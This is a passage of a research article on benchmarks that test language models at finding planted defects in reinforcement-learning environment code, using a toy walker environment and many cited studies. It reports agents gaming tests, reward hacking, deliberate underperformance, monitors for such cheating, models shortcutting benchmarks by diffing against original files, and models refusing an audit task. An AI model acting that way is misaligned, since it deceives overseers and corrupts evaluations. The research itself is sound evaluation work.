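The same distinction determines which potential to use at a time limit. Grześ requires a potential of zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This is right if the return is the sum of the rewards up to that point, but a learner that bootstraps after truncation needs the ordinary potential. With the shaped walker, the correct value of cell 8 is 8 − 24 = −16. If the episode reaches its time limit on a step to cell 9, that step earns −1 + 27 − 24 = 2, and adding the shaped value of cell 9, which is 9 − 27 = −18, gives the correct −16. With the potential set to zero at the limit, the target would be −43. The same line of shaping code can therefore be correct with one learning algorithm and wrong with another.

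### Does a defect have to show up in training?

Another way to test a mutant is to train agents on it and see whether they do worse. Thomas and colleagues train original and mutant agents in pairs that share a random seed, then count how often each succeeds from a set of starting positions. They compare the two success rates in each pair with Fisher's exact test and count the mutant as killed if the difference is significant in at least half of the pairs. They discard a mutant as "likely-equivalent" if it survives even on the starting positions from training.

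This procedure has three weaknesses for a benchmark of reviewers. First, a mutant's survival proves little. Tambon and colleagues found that comparisons of mean reward miss mutants because training is random, and that the definition of "killed" can change the verdict. Second, the procedure leaves out pairs in which the mutant agent succeeds more often than the original, so an observation that leaks the answer could pass as equivalent. Third, Thomas and colleagues drop mutants that fail in more than 90% of the cases where the original succeeds, because such mutants cannot distinguish good tests from bad ones. That rule would exclude the walker's impossible goal, although `self.pos > 10` may be hard for a reader to spot.

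Gou and Lu provide the most direct evidence that training reveals little about defects. Their system, PlugRL, runs the environment and the training program as separate processes that exchange messages, which let them corrupt individual values in transit. They used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, running with HalfCheetah, hopping with Hopper, and pushing an object with a seven-jointed arm called Pusher.

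They injected 21 kinds of fault on three of the tasks and 23 on Hopper:

- They replaced an observation, an action, a reward or the last observation of an episode with zeros, with the value from the previous step or with a value from another copy of the environment, or they rounded it to 16-bit precision.
- They clipped actions to half their range.
- They invented the end of an episode, left out a time limit or reported it as a termination. On Hopper, where an episode ends when the robot falls, they also left out terminations or reported them as time limits.
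- They skipped a step and filled in the missing reply.

Each fault affected one value, 1% of the values it could reach, or all of them. On the pendulum, faults were also tested at 0.1% and 10%. With three random seeds for every combination, this made 900 runs. Five checks were applied to the results.

| Check | What counts as detection | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gain threshold | Average return rises by less than an amount fixed in advance | At most one run in ten at doses up to 10%; 33–48% with every value wrong |
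| Seed spread | Final return lies over three standard deviations from the mean of ten fault-free runs | At most 21% unless every value was wrong |
| Byte identity | Final network weights differ from those of a fault-free run with the same seed | 888 of 900 runs |
| Episode record | Training log disagrees with a record kept beside the environment | Larger reward errors, wrong episode counts and some skipped steps |
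| Step ledger | The two sides' records differ at any step | All 585 runs with a ledger |

The gain threshold and the seed spread both rely on the learning curve, and random variation explains most of their failures. On HalfCheetah, for example, changing one value moved the final return by a median of 85, while the standard deviation between seeds was 146. A learning curve can also make a defective run look good. When every reward was replaced by zero, the logged return was 0, the best possible score on the pendulum, but the trained policies scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

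Gou and Lu then ran every final policy in a clean environment for 50 episodes. Of the 728 runs with faults that had passed both curve checks, 723 scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free runs. All five exceptions were on the pendulum, and the researchers note that they had too few fault-free runs to rule out bad seeds. So most of the faults that the curve checks missed had little or no effect on the quality of the policy. They still changed the network's weights and, where the fault was in the reward, the logged returns. If such a fault affected only one side of a comparison between two learning algorithms, it could look like a difference between the algorithms.

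In 12 runs on Hopper, even the weights stayed identical. The fault made the last observation before a fall wrong, but PPO uses an episode's last observation only when the episode ends at a time limit.

Gou and Lu also tested the mislabelled time limit on the pendulum task. Every pendulum episode ends at the limit, and in one set of three runs they reported all of these endings as terminations. Neither curve check caught any of the three runs. Pardo and colleagues suggest that agents often cope with this defect because the limit is so long that they rarely reach it, the observation contains clues to the time, or the discount factor is small enough to limit the damage. The value target is therefore better evidence for this defect than a training run.

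The step ledger records what the environment received and returned, separately records what the trainer sent and received, and finds the first step where the two records disagree. Because Gou and Lu define a boundary fault as a difference between the two sides, a working ledger must catch every such fault. Their experiment shows that the ledger works in practice. It identified the step and the field each time, reported nothing in 81 runs without a boundary fault, and added a median of 3% to training time on the pendulum. They did not use it on HalfCheetah.

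However, the ledger can't reveal errors inside the environment. If the reward line produces +1 instead of −1, both records contain +1 and agree, so the ledger can't directly test for most of the defects in the catalogue. But a benchmark developer, unlike an ordinary developer, also has the reference version. Running it beside the mutant with the same seed and actions turns the ledger into a test of outputs, and the first step that differs shows where the defect takes effect. If the edit adds a call to the random number generator, though, all later random values shift, and the two versions can look different even when they follow the same probabilities.

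Faults of this kind occur outside experiments. Gou and Lu list nine that raised no error. They found some themselves, and other developers had reported the rest. RLlib, Tianshou and CleanRL provide learning algorithms, while PettingZoo and SuperSuit support environments with several agents.

| Kind | Where | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | RLlib | An agent without a previous observation received 0 instead of its reward |
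| Reward | Tianshou 0.4.2 | Rewards earned during the opponent's move disappeared |
| Action | PettingZoo 1.22 | The code converted one-dimensional continuous actions to integers |
| Final observation | SuperSuit | Data from the reset overwrote the last observation |
| Episode end | A wrapper in MAPPO, a multi-agent training program | Training treated filler steps for dead agents as real |
| Log | Gymnasium 1.3 | In one mode, episodes lost their first reward and one step |
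| Log | CleanRL with Gymnasium 1.3 | The program logged no episodes at all |
| Log | RLlib 2.53 | The log gave one agent's return instead of the sum for several |
| Log | PlugRL's own specification | A program written to the specification produced a logged return of 0 |

The CleanRL fault appeared only because Gou and Lu ran CleanRL with a newer version of Gymnasium than it specifies. The Gymnasium fault affected vectorised environments, which run many copies at once, in a mode that resets each copy within the step that ends its episode. Each copy's first episode was correct but later ones were not, and the maintainers fixed the fault in version 1.4. To expose the error, Gou and Lu used an environment that gives a reward of 1 on the first step, 2 on the second and so on up to 5. Every episode should return 15 in five steps, but the log showed 14 in four steps. An experimenter can test planted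 defects the same way, since unequal rewards show which one is missing.

### Testing a reward on paired transcripts

In a large environment nobody can calculate the optimal policy, and training is a slow and insensitive test. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests the reward function before any training, for language models that search a collection of documents and answer questions with citations. It audits existing reward functions and doesn't plant defects in code, but the method works equally well on a mutant.

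The method starts with a saved transcript of a model's searches, answer and citations. The researchers make only one exact edit, which breaks a rule, then compute the reward for both versions. If the edited transcript scores at least as high as the original, the reward has failed on that pair. They use three main edits. One deletes the searches but keeps the answer, another cites a document that does not exist, and the third cites a real document that the model never retrieved.

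On 593 questions, the original reward never favoured deleting searches or citing nonexistent documents. It favoured citing an unretrieved document in 4.3% of cases when the researchers used the first candidate document, and in 6.7% when they used the highest-scoring of up to eight. The edits clearly lowered the reward on average, so the average alone would have hidden the problem. After the penalty for unretrieved citations was strengthened, the number of successes, meaning cases where the reward favoured the edit, fell to zero. With no successes in n independent questions, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 0.5% for n = 593.

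A stricter reward with more penalties did worse, at 3.4%. In one saved pair, the false citation raised the original reward by about 0.81. The new penalty of 1.2 turned this gain into a loss of 0.39. Under the stricter reward, however, the false citation also removed a different penalty of 0.8 that had applied to the original citation, so the edit produced a net gain of 0.41. Each penalty looks sensible when read alone, so a mutant built on such an interaction could be hard for a reviewer to catch.

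Liu and colleagues also trained a model with the repaired reward. The stronger penalty applied to only 18 of 58,368 training transcripts, in seven groups of answers to the same question. The algorithm compares each answer with the average of its group, so the penalty cancelled out in the two groups where it applied equally to every answer. A training run could therefore hardly have shown whether the repair worked, but the paired test showed this directly.

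For the walker, the direct route and the route with 22 loops make a suitable pair. The reference version scores them 5 and −39, while the version with the bonus of 3 scores them 20 and 42. This reversal proves that the mutant ranks some behaviours differently. It also proves that the optimal policy has changed, because the direct route was optimal under the reference version. A reversal between two suboptimal policies wouldn't prove that, but it can still matter because learning algorithms often stop short of the optimum.

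### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a mutant

A planted change should count as a defect if it changes the code's output in a way that violates a written statement of what the code should do. This is better than accepting any change in output, which would count harmless shaping as a defect. It is also better than requiring damage to the learned policy, which would exclude many silent defects of the kind maintainers fix. The experimenter can then record effects on policies and results as labels. In practice, this takes six steps.

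1. Write down what the environment should do. The statement covers the goal, the meaning of each observation, whether the time limit is part of the task, and whether the scale of the reward matters. Where the answer depends on the learning algorithm, name the algorithm.
2. Check the reference version against this statement, with returns worked out by hand for a few routes. An error here would corrupt both the mutant and the clean control.
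3. Run the two versions side by side on the same seeds and actions. Include routes aimed at the edited line as well as random ones. If 300 random episodes show no difference, the upper bound on the rate of differing episodes is about 1%, but only for random behaviour, which may never reach the relevant state. Reject the mutant unless a difference turns up.
4. Identify the part of the statement that the difference violates. If there is none, reject the mutant as a defect. It can still serve as an extra clean sample, to test whether a reviewer objects to code merely because it looks unusual.
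5. Work out the consequence. For a reward edit, compute the optimal policy if the environment is small enough, or find a pair of routes whose order reverses. For an end signal, compare the value targets. Training runs with many seeds can add information about harm, and *BuggyMLE* attributes harm to single edits, but a flat result should not overrule a clear violation.
6. Save the evidence with the mutant: the seed, the actions, the expected output and the actual output.

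Suppose the statement for the walker specifies that the agent should reach cell 10 in as few steps as possible, that it sees its current position divided by 10, that the 50-step limit is a practical cap, and that the reward can have any scale. The procedure then gives these verdicts.

| Change | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` instead of `==` | Reject | The position never exceeds 10 |
| Every reward doubled | Reject | Same order of returns, and the scale is free |
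| Shaping with zero potential at the goal | Reject | Every terminated episode loses 15 |
| Bonus of 3 for each move right | Accept | 22 loops and the goal earn 42, the direct route 20 |
| Stale observation | Accept | The first move right returns 0.5 instead of 0.6 |
| Time limit reported as termination | Accept | Moving from cell 8 to 9 on step 50 gives a target of −1 instead of 8 |

Some verdicts would change if the documentation were different. If it specified a reward of exactly −1 per step, doubling it would be a defect. If it defined the 50-step limit as part of the task and the observation included the time left, reporting termination would be correct.

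## What should the model be given, and what should it be asked to do?

Once a mutant has passed the six steps, the experimenter has a written statement of what the environment should do, a diff, and a run in which the mutant violates the statement. With these, the experimenter can give a reviewing model several different tasks, and "the model detects the defect" means something different in each.

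### Five tasks, from a verdict to a repair

The table lists the tasks in order of demand, using the walker's impossible goal (`self.pos > 10`) as the example.

| Task | Good answer | What to check it against | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict | Defective | The answer key | Call every file defective |
| Name the line | The termination line | The saved diff | List every line that looks unusual |
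| Explain the consequence | No episode terminates, so no policy earns the bonus | A written description of the defect | Give a warning that fits any file |
| Supply a test | Five moves right should end the episode | Runs of both versions | Submit a routine test that happens to reach the defect |
| Repair the code | Change `>` back to `==` | Tests, or an agent trained on the result | Rewrite the file from its specification |

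A verdict without an explanation is the easiest answer to score, but also the easiest to get right by luck. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models a specification and one hardware module at a time and asked whether the module was correct. GPT-4.1 missed under 2% of the faulty modules but rejected 59% of the correct ones. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but gave the right reason for only 41%.

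Asking the model to name the defective line exposes some of these lucky verdicts. In one of Mahmud's cases, two models flagged a module with a faulty reset but blamed a legal language construct elsewhere. Some defects can't be tied to a single line, though. The walker's stale observation comes from moving a line, so the answer key should accept both the old and the new position. If the defect is a deleted check, there is no line to name. A model can also pick the right line for a bad reason, such as objecting to `reward = 1 + ...` because the number should be a named constant.

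Asking the model to explain a defect's consequence would show whether it understood the defect, but the explanation has to be graded, usually by another model in a large benchmark. Mahmud's two judge models agreed on 93% of explanations, but each was more lenient towards models from its own developer, by up to 9 percentage points. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, first tested the judges on 60 explanations, some describing the real defect and others blaming an unchanged line of the same program. The judges sorted all 60 correctly. In environment code, the experimenter can often ask for a number instead. A model that has understood the flipped step cost can work out that the best return is now 60, a figure that a vague warning about unintended behaviour would not include.

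The experimenter can grade a test without a judge by running it on the code with and without the defect. The counterexample task in *Honesty Is a Race* accepts any input on which the two versions give different outputs. That is too lenient for a defect like the flipped step cost, which any single move exposes, so the model should also state the expected output, here a reward of −1. The mislabelled time limit is harder to expose, because the test has to keep the walker away from cell 10 for 50 steps.

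When the reward comes from a test suite, the equivalent is a wrong solution that earns the reward. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes having an attacking model try to write incorrect patches that pass a task's tests. A successful attack proves that the tests are too weak, but a failed one may only mean that the model wasn't capable enough to exploit them.

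*BuggyMLE* asks models to repair machine learning code. A model can repair a file without finding the defect, even though repair looks like the hardest task. In *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, Zhu and Ranawat (2026) gave models faulty hardware code, its specification, or both.

| Model | Faulty code only | Both | Specification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.3% | 81.5% | 76.9% |
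| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.5% | 51.6% | 70.0% |

GPT-5.5 did almost as well without seeing the code it was supposed to repair, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better. The walker is so short that any capable model could write it from scratch given a good description. A repair benchmark therefore needs a run in which the model gets only the specification, although this can't show whether a particular repair came from diagnosing the defect or rewriting the code.

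Asking a model to explain and fix code as well as judge it can change its verdict. Farrag had six models review the same short Python and Java programs under three prompts. They rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when asked for a fix as well. They missed about 1% of the faulty programs with or without the extra requests. Some of the programs labelled correct had real defects, and with corrected labels the rejection rate was 3.7% for the verdict-only prompt and 5.9% for the prompt that also asked for an explanation and a fix. The original study, Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), found a much larger increase, from 41.9% to 60.7% by Farrag's averages.

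The order of the answer also affects accuracy. For three models that normally answered briefly, Mahmud found that putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic step by step raised it further, but only if the tracing came before the verdict. When the verdict came first, models sometimes contradicted it in their explanation but left it unchanged. The safest design is to collect verdicts in one run, with the reasoning first, and to ask for the defective lines, their consequences and tests in a separate run.

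### EvalXRL: scoring a diagnosis by the repaired agent

Rachum and colleagues have designed EvalXRL, a repair benchmark for reinforcement learning. It is meant to compare explanation methods, tools that show why a trained agent acts as it does. A language model receives a malfunctioning agent and one such method, and has to make the agent perform better. The model can read the source code, run experiments and retrain the agent.

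The researchers inject each malfunction as a diff to the training code or the environment. Besides the treasure hunt, they plan to use a data centre's cooling system and a network of traffic lights. One planned malfunction is an observation defect, in which a temperature sensor reads 5°C too high. Others lie outside the code, such as a cooling agent trained on summer weather that has to work in winter.

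The repair score is

score = (P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken), clipped to lie between 0 and 1,

where P_post is the performance of the repaired agent, P_broken that of the malfunctioning agent and P_clean that of an agent without the malfunction. A separate container that the coder cannot modify measures the performance.

For the walker with the flipped step cost, performance is the return under the reference version. The clean agent earns 5, and the broken agent, which arrives on step 50, earns −40. A repaired agent that goes straight to the goal scores 1, and one that takes 32 steps earns −22 and scores (−22 + 40) / 45 = 0.4. A repaired agent that never arrives earns −50, which gives a score of −0.22 before clipping and 0 after. The researchers also plan to report the unclipped score so that harmful repairs remain visible.

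Two controls accompany the explanation methods. In the no-method baseline, the coder has only the source code, the agent's parameters and the environment. In the "cheat oracle" control, the coder receives a plain description of the malfunction. The gap between the oracle's result and a perfect repair indicates how much of the difficulty comes from engineering a fix for the malfunction rather than diagnosing it. Each combination of malfunction and method gets at least six runs, and a method's main result is its improvement over the baseline.

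Rachum and colleagues state three hypotheses:

- Different methods will help with different malfunctions, so no single ranking of methods will be adequate.
- The oracle will score high but not always perfectly, because a known fault can still be hard to fix.
- In at least one case, a method will make the coder do worse than the baseline, probably by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

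They had no results when they published the design in August 2026, and no follow-up with results seems to have appeared.

EvalXRL's no-method baseline is closest to a test of reviewing models, but it would measure something different. Every agent in the design is broken and the coder knows it, so there are no false alarms to count. The coder also never has to name the cause, because the researchers expect judgments about the cause to be subjective. The score fails for many silent defects. If a walker trained with the mislabelled time limit still goes straight to the goal, P_broken equals P_clean and the formula divides by zero. EvalXRL would suit defects that visibly damage an agent, but a review benchmark also has to cover defects that don't.

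### A written specification or none

Suppose the walker's reward line starts with −2 instead of −1. The direct route now earns 0 instead of 5 and is still the best. The −2 is a defect if the designer wanted a step penalty of 1 and mistyped it, and correct if the designer wanted 2. The file is identical in both cases, so a model that sees only the file can't tell them apart. On such files its detection rate must equal its false alarm rate, however capable it is.

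The difference can also change the agent's best policy. If we add a smaller prize of 3 at cell 4 that ends the episode, then with a step cost of 1, the walker earns 5 by going to cell 10 and 2 by going to cell 4. With a step cost of 2, it earns 0 and 1, so the best policy is to take the smaller prize. Even then, a reader can't tell from the code which policy the designer wanted.

Other defects need no separate specification. The impossible goal contradicts the clipping line, and the mislabelled time limit contradicts the public definition of the two end signals. To test review without a specification, an experimenter should either use only defects of this kind or allow conditional answers such as "defective if each step should cost 1". *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) does something similar for security flaws, reporting several findings with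 explanations instead of a single yes or no.

In the other condition, the model receives the written statement from the previous section. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026) reports that conventional code scanners do not detect mismatches between code and written requirements, so a language model could add something here. In the paper's system, one step extracts explicit rules from the requirements and a second agent checks the code against them.

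A specification can also reveal the defect if it includes a sentence such as "never report the time limit as a termination" only with the mutant that mislabels the time limit. The experimenter should write one specification per environment before planting any defects and use it unchanged for every mutant and for the reference version. The specification should also be complete, because models fill gaps with requirements of their own. Mahmud found that models had rejected some correct modules for breaking timing or coding style rules that the specification never mentioned.

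### Reading, running or training

A model that can only read the code has to infer how the walker behaves. If it can also run the code, it can move the walker five cells to the right and see that the episode doesn't end. Running code makes many defects easier to find, but only if the model runs the code it was asked to review. Farrag let a coding agent run Python while it reviewed 300 programs. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of these it first replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix. It missed none of the faulty programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones.

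In the same study, showing models the results of running the specification's examples, instead of letting them choose what to run, had little effect. Models rejected correct programs 1.5 points less often, and with corrected labels the change was too small to distinguish from zero. For an environment, the equivalent would be a log of a few episodes, which helps only if one of them reaches the defect. A step ledger of the mutant alone would not help.

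Letting the model train an agent takes the most compute and often adds little. Training would expose the impossible goal, but the flipped step cost would look like a success unless the model also checked episode lengths. A learning curve rarely shows defects such as the mislabelled time limit, so a short run could even mislead the model into declaring the code clean. If the benchmark allows training, each model should get the same budget, and the results should be reported separately from those for reading and running.

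Tools also let a model cheat. If the mutants come from a public library such as Gymnasium, a model with a command line may find the original file in an installed package or download it, then find the defect by comparing the two files instead of reviewing the code. The coding agents of Du and colleagues took similar shortcuts. EvalXRL's containers have no internet access, but the experimenter also has to remove installed copies and the repository's history. The model may still remember the original code from its training data, so a benchmark should include some newly written environments.

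### One file or a whole repository

Security researchers have found that reviewers often can't tell whether a function is vulnerable from its code alone. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from three datasets and found none that a reviewer could identify as vulnerable without context from outside the function. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives the example of a function that can read past the end of a buffer, where the evidence is in a type definition and in the code that calls the function.

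Environment code has the same problem. An environment file that always returns `False` for truncation can be correct if a wrapper handles the time limit, but a model that sees only this file cannot tell whether the limit is handled elsewhere or missing. The model may also need the reward weights, which can be in a configuration file, and the learning algorithm, because the correct shaping at a time limit depends on it, as the previous section showed.

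*Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that adding context alone did little to overcome the limits of reviewing single functions. *Graph Is the Verifier* gives the model a tool to request the code it needs. An experimenter can test the same mutants in a single-file version and a repository version. The single-file version is fair only if the file and the specification together contain everything needed for the verdict. The repository version also measures whether the model can find the relevant files.

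### What the model knows about the odds

If the prompt tells the model that the file contains a defect, the model's verdict on whether there is one is uninformative, and the model only has to locate the defect. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model can find a defect once it is looking for one, but it can't produce a false alarm rate. The same prompt would be false for clean code, and models tend to act on such false statements. Farrag cites an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which agents damaged correct work after being told it was faulty.

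Telling a model that code has already been checked can make it find fewer problems. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on code smells, which are signs of poor design rather than errors. When the prompt claimed that the code had already passed an automatic analysis, the models missed every example of certain smells. A comment such as `# reward checked` in an environment file could have the same effect, so the experimenter should remove such comments or keep them identical in both versions.

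A neutral prompt would say that the file may or may not contain a defect. A second run could also state what share of the benchmark's files are clean, such as half. If the model then finds more defects but also raises more false alarms, the added information has made it more likely to flag code, but no better at telling good code from bad. The stated share should be accurate for the benchmark, though a benchmark in which half the files are defective will differ from most real code.

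### One sample or several

A model can be shown the clean and mutated versions separately and still be scored on them as a pair. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested models on vulnerable functions and their corrected versions, one at a time. On 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score (which combines precision with the share of defects found) of seven leading models. Yet it flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and judged both correctly in only 11%. Testing samples without their counterparts would have hidden this, because a model can appear to detect defects while responding mainly to code that the two versions share.

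Showing the model the correct and defective versions together gives it a different, easier task. A diff tool can find the changed line, so the model only has to decide which version is right. In Mahmud's experiment, most models chose the correct module more reliably than they judged the two separately. The order affected weaker models' answers, and Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer on 20 of 114 pairs when the modules were swapped. In practice, a reviewer rarely has a correct copy, although someone reviewing a change to working code does see the old version.

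Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested a looser form of comparison in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their benchmark, TRACE, measures whether models recognise cheating in transcripts of coding sessions, not whether they find defects in code. A coding agent generated the transcripts from a list of 54 categories of cheating, such as editing the tests or raising a time limit instead of speeding up slow code. After three software engineers reviewed the transcripts, 517 remained, and 249 of those contained no cheating.

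The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw transcripts one at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. TRACE calls this score the detection rate, but it is a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for cheating and for benign transcripts, not the share of cheating that the model found. Tossing a coin for each of the 517 transcripts would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored low on single transcripts because it was too cautious. It made no false accusations but missed most of the cheating. Its score rose by 34 points when it saw transcripts in groups of ten.

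The groups mixed cheating and benign transcripts that were not matched pairs, so the improvement suggests that even loosely related examples help a model decide what is normal. An experimenter could test this for environment code by showing a model a mutant together with several clean environments from the same library. The scores do not carry over to code, because transcripts contain evidence that code lacks, such as the agent's account of what it did. Transcripts also contain distractions, such as a user who accepts the result, that often led models to excuse the cheating. Results vary even among transcripts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a model judge highly effective at recognising unambiguous cheating.

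### Baselines a reviewing model should beat

The simplest baseline is an interface checker. Gymnasium's `check_env`, which is based on a checker from the reinforcement learning library Stable Baselines3, verifies, among other things, that observations after a reset lie in the declared range and that the same seed and action produce the same result. The Stable Baselines3 version also requires the reward to be a number and the end signal to be true or false. Neither checker compares the reward with what the designer intended.

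Simple range checks go a little further. For the walker, a short script could play random episodes and check that every reward is between −1 and 9, every observation is between 0 and 1, and no episode exceeds 50 steps. It could also require at least one of 20 episodes to end before the limit. About half of random episodes in the reference version end early, so it would fail this check by chance only about one time in a million.

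| Mutant | Interface checker | Range checks | With the added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped step cost | Missed | Caught: reaching the goal earns 11 | Caught |
| Impossible goal | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Stale observation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Mislabelled time limit | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A script of about 20 lines can find the first two of these defects, so a model that finds only those two adds nothing. The experimenter should therefore report separately how many defects a model finds that the scripts miss.

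A reviewer that flags everything is a useful baseline. Its F1 is 0.67 on a set that is half clean. The best of the seven leading models scored about the same on Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000 pairs.

The last baseline is human performance, for which there is almost no evidence. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues with an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% when they saw examples of how the agent would react to slightly different situations. However, they were watching an agent, not reading code. A suitable human baseline would give reinforcement learning engineers the same files, specification and tools as the model, with a fixed amount of time for each file.

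## How should detections, false alarms and misses be scored?

Before computing any score, the experimenter has to decide for each file whether the model reported the planted defect, found another real defect or objected to correct code, and then count these outcomes. The rules for these decisions can change the result more than the choice of metric does.

### When does a report match the planted defect?

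A report can be right about a defect's location in the code, its mechanism (what the code does wrong) and its consequence. For example, a model reviewing the walker's mislabelled time limit, where the last line ends in `terminated or truncated, False`, might report any of the following.

| Report | Place | Mechanism | Consequence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last line reports the time limit as termination, so the learner ignores later rewards | Right | Right | Right | Hit |
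| The last line merges the two end signals, so episodes end too early | Right | Right | Wrong | Hit |
| `truncated` is always returned as `False`, even after 50 steps | Right | Right | None given | Hit |
| The last line should also return a diagnostic dictionary | Right | Wrong | None given | Miss |
| Value estimates may be inaccurate | None given | None given | Too vague | Miss |

Credit for a detection should depend on whether the model correctly identifies the defect's mechanism. A programmer who knows the mechanism can repair the code even if the model predicts the wrong consequence, so the experimenter can score consequences separately. The location matters mainly when a file has several similar lines, such as five reward terms, one of which has the wrong sign.

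Before any model runs, the answer key should list the different correct ways to describe a defect. For the stale observation, "the code reads the observation too early" and "the code moves the walker too late" are both correct.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had a program do all the matching. They used data from a public stroke trial to train four kinds of model for each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each of these eight clean models, with one flaw in each copy. The models output log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of the outcome, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

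| Planted flaw | A report matched if |
|---|---|
| Log-odds lowered by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions | Its group overlapped enough with the planted one, and it gave a shift of −0.5 or lower |
| An established risk factor, such as age, had its effect reversed | It named the factor |
| Log-odds jumped by 1 at some age, blood pressure or delay | It named the input and the direction, and put the jump within 10% of the input's range |

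For groups, "enough" meant that the patients in both groups made up at least half of the patients in either. Liu and Yang fixed these rules before any run. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could query a model for predictions but could not see its code, and the prompt did not mention planted flaws.

The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the weakest of the planted reversals. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for these three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. The task was also easier than an open-ended review, because the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. The auditor tested a model's behaviour, whereas a reviewer of environment code has to read a program.

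A program could score reports on environment code by similar rules if each report gave line numbers, a defect type from a fixed list, and the expected and actual values on one step. But the list would show the model what to look for. Free-text reports avoid this problem but need a judge to score them.

### Duplicates, long lists and defects nobody planted

GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems across all 96 runs on clean and flawed models, and the program could check 1,089 of them against the audited model. Their precision depends heavily on what counts as correct.

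| A report is correct if it | Precision |
|---|---|
| matches the planted flaw (one match per run) | about 6% |
| passes the check that Liu and Yang fixed in advance | 40% |
| describes something present in the model, however small or local | 85% |

Liu and Yang expected at most 10% of the reports to fail their check, but 60% did. Most of the failed reports described real but small jumps in the predictions of models built from decision trees, which always change in steps. The check required a jump of at least 0.25, and the median jump that failed was 0.15. The 85% figure comes from categories that the researchers defined after seeing the results and that have no minimum size, so it shows that most of the reports weren't made up, but not that they were useful. For environment code, the written specification has to define in advance which departures from it matter.

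A model that lists many problems can also include the defect by chance. The walker's functions contain nine lines, so a model that names three of them at random includes the defective one a third of the time. The experimenter can limit the number of reports per file. Alternatively, the model can rank its reports, and the experimenter can also score the first one alone. Ranking worked well in the clinical audit, where the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models listed at least one problem, which is a false alarm rate of 88% if any report counts as an alarm.

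The order of findings matters to readers. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tests AI investigators' written reports and gives 70% of the score for covering the known findings and 30% for the summary. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4%, compared with 51.5% for the best model, partly because it was worse at choosing which findings to include.

The remaining cases need fixed rules too:

| Case | How to count it |
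|---|---|
| Second report of the same planted defect | Merge it with the first |
| Wrong report on a file with a planted defect | Lowers precision but leaves the false alarm rate unchanged |
| Objection to a harmless edit | False alarm, in a separate category |
| Suggestion about style | Ignore it if the model labelled it as a suggestion |
| Real defect that nobody planted | Neither a hit nor a false alarm; correct the file and its mutants |
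| Refusal or unreadable reply | Miss on a defective file; report separately on a clean one |

Harmless edits, such as the equivalent mutants described earlier, should have a separate false alarm rate because they look more suspicious than untouched code. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) similarly reports false alarms from monitors that look for cheating by AI agents separately for agents that failed honestly and agents that succeeded honestly. A single rate would depend on the mix of the two.

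Unplanted defects can badly distort the results. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, compiled 10,919 transcripts of agents at work to test whether monitors can recognise cheating and deliberate underperformance. Reviewers had confirmed 1,014 of the transcripts as benign. Another 8,229 were only presumed benign, and METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect monitor would therefore appear to have a 6% false alarm rate on the presumed set. METR reports its results only on reviewed transcripts.

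When a model reports an unplanted defect, the experimenter should confirm it with the procedure used for mutants, ideally by running the code. Checking only flagged files would bias the scores, because corrections could remove false alarms but never add misses. The experimenter should therefore check a random sample of unflagged clean files in the same way.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on METR's transcripts, but both models refused the task.

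### How many independent tests are there?

In the clinical audit, the three runs on each model always agreed: GPT-6 Astra found the flaw every time or never. The second and third runs therefore added no information about how many flaws it can find. With n runs in total, m runs per defect and a correlation ρ between runs on the same defect, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here ρ was 1, so the 72 runs counted as 72 / 3 = 24 independent runs. If ρ had been 0.5, they would have counted as 36. Liu and Yang's 95% interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. Treating all 72 runs as independent would have given 88% to 99%. When runs on the same defect agree this closely, an experimenter learns more from testing a new defect than from running an old one again.

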